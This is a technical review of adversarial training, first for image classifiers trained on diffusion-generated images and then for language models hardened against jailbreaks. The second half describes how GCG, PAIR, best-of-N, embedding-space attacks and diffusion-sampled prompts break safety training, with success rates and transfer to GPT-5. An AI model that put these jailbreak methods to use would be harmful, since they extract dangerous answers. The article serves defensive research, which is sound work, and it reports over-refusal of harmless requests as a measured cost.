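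The ImageNet experiments used four million generated 256-by-256-pixel images and started from pretrained networks. The classifiers were trained on PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255. The table also gives their accuracy under an attack they had not trained on, which limits the overall size of the perturbation.

| Classifier and attack | PGD training | With denoiser features | With generated images | With both |
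|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, per-pixel limit | 49.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16, per-pixel limit | 51.6% | 53.0% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, overall limit | 40.0% | 44.7% | 43.5% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/16, overall limit | 53.3% | 55.4% | 50.8% | 55.8% |

Generated images helped more on ImageNet here than in Gowal and colleagues' 2021 experiments, where five million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 by only 0.9 points. The generators, networks and starting points all differ, so better images may explain only part of the change.

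The last row is a reason for caution because generated images made the vision transformer more robust to the attack it trained on but less robust to the other one. Only the denoiser's features reversed that loss of robustness. ConvNeXt-B didn't show this pattern.

The features seem to be useful because the network learned them by generating images. Replacing them with features from a classifier trained on equally noisy images lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without any extra term. On ImageNet, features from three widely used networks that learned without labels or from captions made training collapse.

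### Standings on RobustBench

The leaderboard reflects how common generated images have become. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the software package that accompanies it, rank the models available for download. In the May 2026 version, whose newest entries are from 2024, the leaders under per-pixel attacks were:

| Dataset | Leading model | Robust accuracy | Runner-up | Robust accuracy |
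|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | MeanSparse | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 42.7% | MeanSparse | 42.3% |
| ImageNet | MIMIR | 59.7% | Liu et al. | 59.6% |

At least six of the top ten CIFAR-10 models were trained on diffusion images. The best model that used extra photographs instead, from Rebuffi and colleagues, ranked eleventh with 66.6%. The vision transformer that learned from the denoiser's features isn't on the list, but its 72.0% would put it third.

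None of the models from Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang, Bartoldson and their colleagues appears in the ImageNet ranking. The top two entries are both Swin-L, a large vision transformer. The ConvNeXt-B that used generated images and denoiser features would rank eighth, at 56.4%, just ahead of the listed models of similar size.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that always give the same answer for the same image and run no optimisation when classifying it. These rules exclude purification with random noise at test time, so the ranking measures only what diffusion contributes during training.

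### Millions of images, and only small perturbations

Wang and colleagues themselves call it inefficient to need millions of generated images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Their largest set has a thousand generated images for every real one. This is less of a problem in a short training run, where 500,000 images give most of the benefit, as the table of set sizes shows. Setting a record still takes far more images, and under the scaling law each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data.

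Sampling is a greater burden for larger images. Training one of the ImageNet classifiers with generated images took about 20 minutes per epoch on four H100 GPUs, or 5.6 GPU-days for 100 epochs. At the three seconds per image that Huang and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion on an older V100, sampling four million images would take 139 GPU-days. The ImageNet experiments used a different generator, and newer GPUs are much faster, but even if sampling were ten times faster, it would take more than twice as many GPU-days as training. On ImageNet, sampling in advance may therefore be practical only because several training runs can use the same images.

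The other objection is that the classifier is still trained only against small perturbations, because PGD alters the generated images within the same small limit as the real ones. All the records above are therefore for small perturbations. Classifiers trained with PGD have done badly against the unrestricted examples of AdvDiff and similar attacks, and none of these papers tests whether adding millions of ordinary generated images would change that. The added images might help somewhat by showing the classifier more kinds of frogs and trucks, but PGD still searches only among small changes to each image.

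Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations can do worse than ordinary ones on everyday changes to an image. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained ones managed 22.0% to 38.8%. Fog changes a picture by far more than the 8 brightness levels per pixel that AutoAttack allows. Those three classifiers predate the use of diffusion images, and adversarial training helps on average across many types of image corruption.

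## Adversarial prompts sampled in advance for language models

An adversarial example for a chatbot is a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of a model trained to refuse. Adversarial training works much as it does for images, by finding such prompts and training the model to refuse them. Refusal is the right answer however a harmful request is worded, so the training doesn't need a perturbation budget to keep the label correct. The label is still wrong if a generated prompt is actually harmless, and training on it teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

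*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which samples adversarial prompts from a diffusion model before training and attacks them again at every update. (A different group developed ResAdv-DDIM.) DAT resembles sampling images in advance and attacking them with PGD, except that the sampled prompts are already adversarial.

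### The cost of searching for words

PGD changes every pixel slightly, but an attacker can only change a language model's input by swapping whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest swaps, then runs the model on many candidates to find the best one. A full search takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one prompt.

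In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated how much computation R2D2 needs. R2D2 was the first method to make language models resist a variety of attacks by training on GCG prompts. It shortens the search drastically, but each prompt still takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes, and the whole run takes 165.6 million passes. One weight update took 1,568 seconds on a single A100, compared with 3.2 seconds for the method they proposed, though R2D2's batches were four times as large.

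At 1,568 seconds per update, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days on one GPU. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) cites only 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, probably because R2D2 doesn't renew every attack at every update. Generating new attacks for 2,000 batches of 256 prompts would take 1.3 billion passes, about eight times the total that Xhonneux and colleagues list. So even the best-known method that searches for words during training trains partly on stale examples.

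MixAT, the method Dékány and colleagues developed, trains on paraphrased requests. It took 1 hour 40 minutes to train Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on one H200 GPU. When GCG prompts made up 10% of the training examples, training took 12 hours 50 minutes, even though each GCG search ran for only 100 steps instead of the 500 used in testing.

### Attacking embeddings instead of words

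The cheaper method skips the words. Before a language model processes a token, it turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the model can change those numbers gradually. If $x$ stands for the embedded prompt and $y$ for a harmful response, the attack repeats

$$\delta^{k+1} = \delta^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^{k}).$$

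The attack is PGD applied to embeddings instead of pixels. It makes a particular harmful response more likely, rather than making a correct label less likely. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, while R2D2's shortened search takes 128 times as many passes. Xhonneux and colleagues put the reduction over a whole training run at a factor of at least 299.

The weight update then minimises

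$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta),$$

which makes the harmful response less likely and the refusal more likely. Training on ordinary conversations, or an added penalty for drifting away from the original model, keeps the model from refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that robustness to attacks on embeddings carried over to attacks that use real text, even though most altered embeddings don't correspond to any token and so can't be typed as a prompt. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 10% of the time against their version of the Zephyr-7B model and 40% against the R2D2 version. In a control run on a smaller model, the same fine-tuning without any attack gave no robustness.

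Training on a fixed set of written attacks can work better than training on embedding attacks. *SecPO* (2026) compares the two for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing for somebody else. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on the fixed set, compared with 2.2% to 7.0% for six versions of the embedding attack.

### Too few prompts, or too weak a search

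Models trained on embedding attacks still have surprisingly simple weaknesses. They may refuse a request in one form and answer it when somebody rewords or translates it. Hu and colleagues explain this by splitting the error in adversarial training into two parts. What a developer wants to minimise is the robust risk over all the prompts that people might write:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

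Here $\tilde q$ is the distribution of natural prompts and responses in which the response is harmful, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes to the embeddings. In practice the developer averages over a small set of written prompts, which may cover $\tilde q$ poorly. The search for $\delta$ may also miss the worst change near each prompt. A stronger inner loop fixes the search but doesn't widen the coverage, and neither does changing the training objective. For example, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a term to the embedding method's objective but trains on the same collection of harmful requests as before.

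DAT replaces the small set with prompts from a diffusion model. Call the resulting risk $R_{\text{diff}}$. It averages over the same harmful responses, but the diffusion model supplies the prompts. Hu and colleagues prove that

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The worst-case loss must always lie between $-M$ and $M$. $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the difference between the diffusion model's prompts for a given harmful response and natural ones, averaged over the responses. This difference is measured by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

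Turning one distribution into the other means moving a share of the probability equal to the total variation. Moving it can change the loss by at most $2M$, the width of the loss's range. Averaging over the harmful responses gives the bound $2M\varepsilon$. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1.

Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for a real diffusion model, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for any trained system. It also covers only the diffusion model's unfiltered prompts, while DAT keeps the most effective 1.6%. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, the distribution of the kept prompts would be at a total variation distance of about 0.984 from the original. The bound would then be $1.97M$, barely below the $2M$ that holds for any two risks in this range. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from the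 experiments.

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues also depart from the theory by putting practically no limit on the size of $\delta$ and relying on the number of attack steps to restrain it. Better coverage can help only because a short search stays near its starting point. If the search found the worst change of any size, it would reach the same point from every prompt of a given length, and the developer's choice of starting prompts wouldn't matter.

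### From 100,000 samples to 1,600 prompts

An ordinary language model writes from left to right and learns which responses are likely to follow a prompt. A diffusion language model fills in masked text over several steps and in any order, so it can also estimate which prompts are likely to precede a given response. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) showed that such models can propose adversarial prompts without access to the model under attack.

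Hu and colleagues used the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful request in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The model to be trained then answered every prompt, and an automated judge scored how harmful each answer was. The researchers kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts for each kind of request, or 1,600 of the original 100,000. During training, they ran the embedding attack on these prompts against the current weights, using 20 steps for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B.

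The paper's appendix lists six epochs and a batch size of eight, but neither the number of denoising steps nor any GPU time. Lüdke and colleagues used 64 steps per prompt with a related model. If DAT did the same, the costs would be roughly these:

| Stage | Passes |
|---|---|
| Sampling 100,000 prompts | 6.4 million |
| Sampling, per prompt kept | 4,000 |
| R2D2's shortened search, per prompt | 2,570 |
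| Embedding attacks on 1,600 prompts over six epochs, Llama3-8B | 384,000 |

The last row counts forward and backward passes, assuming that each epoch uses every prompt once. None of the rows includes the filter, which needs 100,000 complete answers from the model and a judgment on each.

On this estimate, the filter discards so many of the diffusion model's prompts that each one kept takes more passes than R2D2's search, though far fewer than a full GCG search. Sampling would take about 17 times as many passes as all the embedding attacks together. The method is still practical because sampling happens once, for only 100 requests, and the samples don't depend on the model to be trained. A developer could use the same 100,000 samples for several models and rerun only the filter.

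### Results on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly garbled versions of a request. The "diffusion" column shows the results of a test with 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model. A request counts as broken if any attack succeeds, including a fifth attack, not shown here, that repeats the unaltered request 1,000 times. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

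| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Broken by at least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding attacks only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
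| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Embedding attacks only | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

At least one attack succeeded against Llama3-8B trained with DAT on 36% of requests, compared with 77% for the next best method, MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%.

Almost all of this lead comes from the diffusion column. Against GCG, PAIR and best-of-N, DAT is about as good as MixAT, and on Llama3-8B it is slightly worse against GCG and PAIR. The diffusion attack produces prompts in the same way as DAT's own training data. In AdvDiff's experiment on handwritten digits, each kind of training similarly helped most against its own attack. DAT was tested on requests from a different benchmark, so it learned more than a list of prompts. But the test prompts were fixed and were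 not adapted to the DAT models. Lüdke and colleagues mention later work that trains the diffusion model to attack better, but the DAT results don't include such an attacker.

DAT made both models much less helpful. Llama3-8B answered 46.4% of the harmless requests, down from 66.0%, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.8% to the same 46.4%. On Llama3-8B, training on embedding attacks alone caused the same drop, so adding the diffusion prompts improved robustness without further loss of helpfulness. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding them lowered the rate by another eight points, though MixAT caused a larger drop. General knowledge declined less. Llama3-8B's score on the MMLU exam questions didn't change, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, and its score on the easier of two science tests fell by 4.6 points.

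These success rates also depend on the judge, an automated one called StrongREJECT. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that this judge had called harmful, with the same threshold that Hu and colleagues use. The paper reports that automated judges considerably overestimate attack success, and that attacks with many attempts, such as best-of-N, benefit most. This is easy to see with a little arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, independently each time, then the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts is

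$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

No best-of-N attack succeeded against DAT's Llama3-8B in 1,000 attempts per request, so the judge must rarely mistake that model's refusals for successful attacks. It may misjudge longer, evasive answers more often. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, since the judge's error rates would have to differ greatly between methods to produce a gap of 36% to 77%.

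### What each part contributes

The ablations on Llama3-8B support the split into two kinds of error. The model trained on diffusion prompts without the embedding attack resisted other diffusion prompts well, but best-of-N broke it on 88% of requests. Attacks also broke the model trained on embedding attacks without diffusion prompts on 88% of requests, and all the successful attacks were diffusion prompts. Training on both reduced the figure to 36%. The embedding attack takes little computation, so it is worth including.

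Hu and colleagues then varied the number of training prompts per request. Diffusion prompts broke the trained model 54% of the time with one prompt per request and 22% with 16, while helpfulness stayed at about 40%. The main DAT model was less robust, as these prompts broke it 32% of the time, but it answered more harmless requests, which may explain the difference. These runs stop at 16 prompts, so it isn't clear where the benefit levels off. On CIFAR-10, generated images kept helping until there were many per real photograph.

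The choice of prompts mattered even more. Training on the 16 best of each 1,000 samples gave 78% robustness to diffusion prompts, while training on the 16 worst gave 39%, at equal helpfulness. Even a single good prompt per request gave 46%. A developer could therefore save little by skipping the filter, even though it discards 98,400 samples.

Hu and colleagues conclude that prompts which fail to elicit harmful answers don't help much, but this may understate their value. A model trained on embedding attacks alone resisted only 12% of diffusion attacks in the main experiment, so even the worst samples seem to have added a good deal, if the settings were similar enough to compare. The experiment also leaves out a middle option, 16 prompts picked at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from the diffusion model's variety and how much from the filter.

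### Why the fixed set lasts

An adversarial example, including one for a language model, usually becomes less effective as the model's weights change. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's attacks against the original model instead of renewing them during training, the share of requests on which at least one attack broke Llama3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. DAT never replaces its 1,600 prompts either, yet it does better than MixAT.

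The diffusion prompts should transfer between models partly because they don't exploit the quirks of one model's weights. Lüdke and colleagues argue that language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they learn largely the same associations between prompts and responses. A prompt that naturally precedes a harmful response should therefore work on many models. Hu and colleagues call such prompts data-specific and call prompts like those from GCG model-specific.

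Lüdke and colleagues tested GCG prompts optimised on Llama3-8B against a version of the same model that had been through latent adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal activations. This is close to a direct test of whether prompts sampled in advance stop working as a model is trained, because the two models differ mainly in the adversarial training. The GCG prompts broke the original model on 70% of requests and the hardened version on none. Diffusion prompts, made without access to either model, broke the original on 100% of requests and the hardened version on 98%. They also broke GPT-5 on 53% of requests, compared with 4% for transferred GCG prompts.

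Those figures are for 2,000 diffusion prompts per request on the Llama models and 100 on GPT-5. Many attempts alone aren't enough, since 2,000 garbled versions of each request broke the hardened model only 6% of the time. But a set of 2,000 prompts can stay effective even if most of them stop working, and DAT trains on just 16.

The embedding attack partly compensates for the age of the prompts. It starts from an old prompt but searches against the model's current weights, so part of every training example is computed for the current model, unlike in MixAT's fixed version.

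The filter is the part of DAT most likely to become outdated, because it picks the prompts that worked best on the model before training. A developer could run it again halfway through training on the 98,400 discarded samples, which would require new answers and judgments but no denoising. Hu and colleagues don't report trying this or comparing the fixed set with newly sampled prompts, so their results don't show how much robustness is lost by keeping the set fixed.
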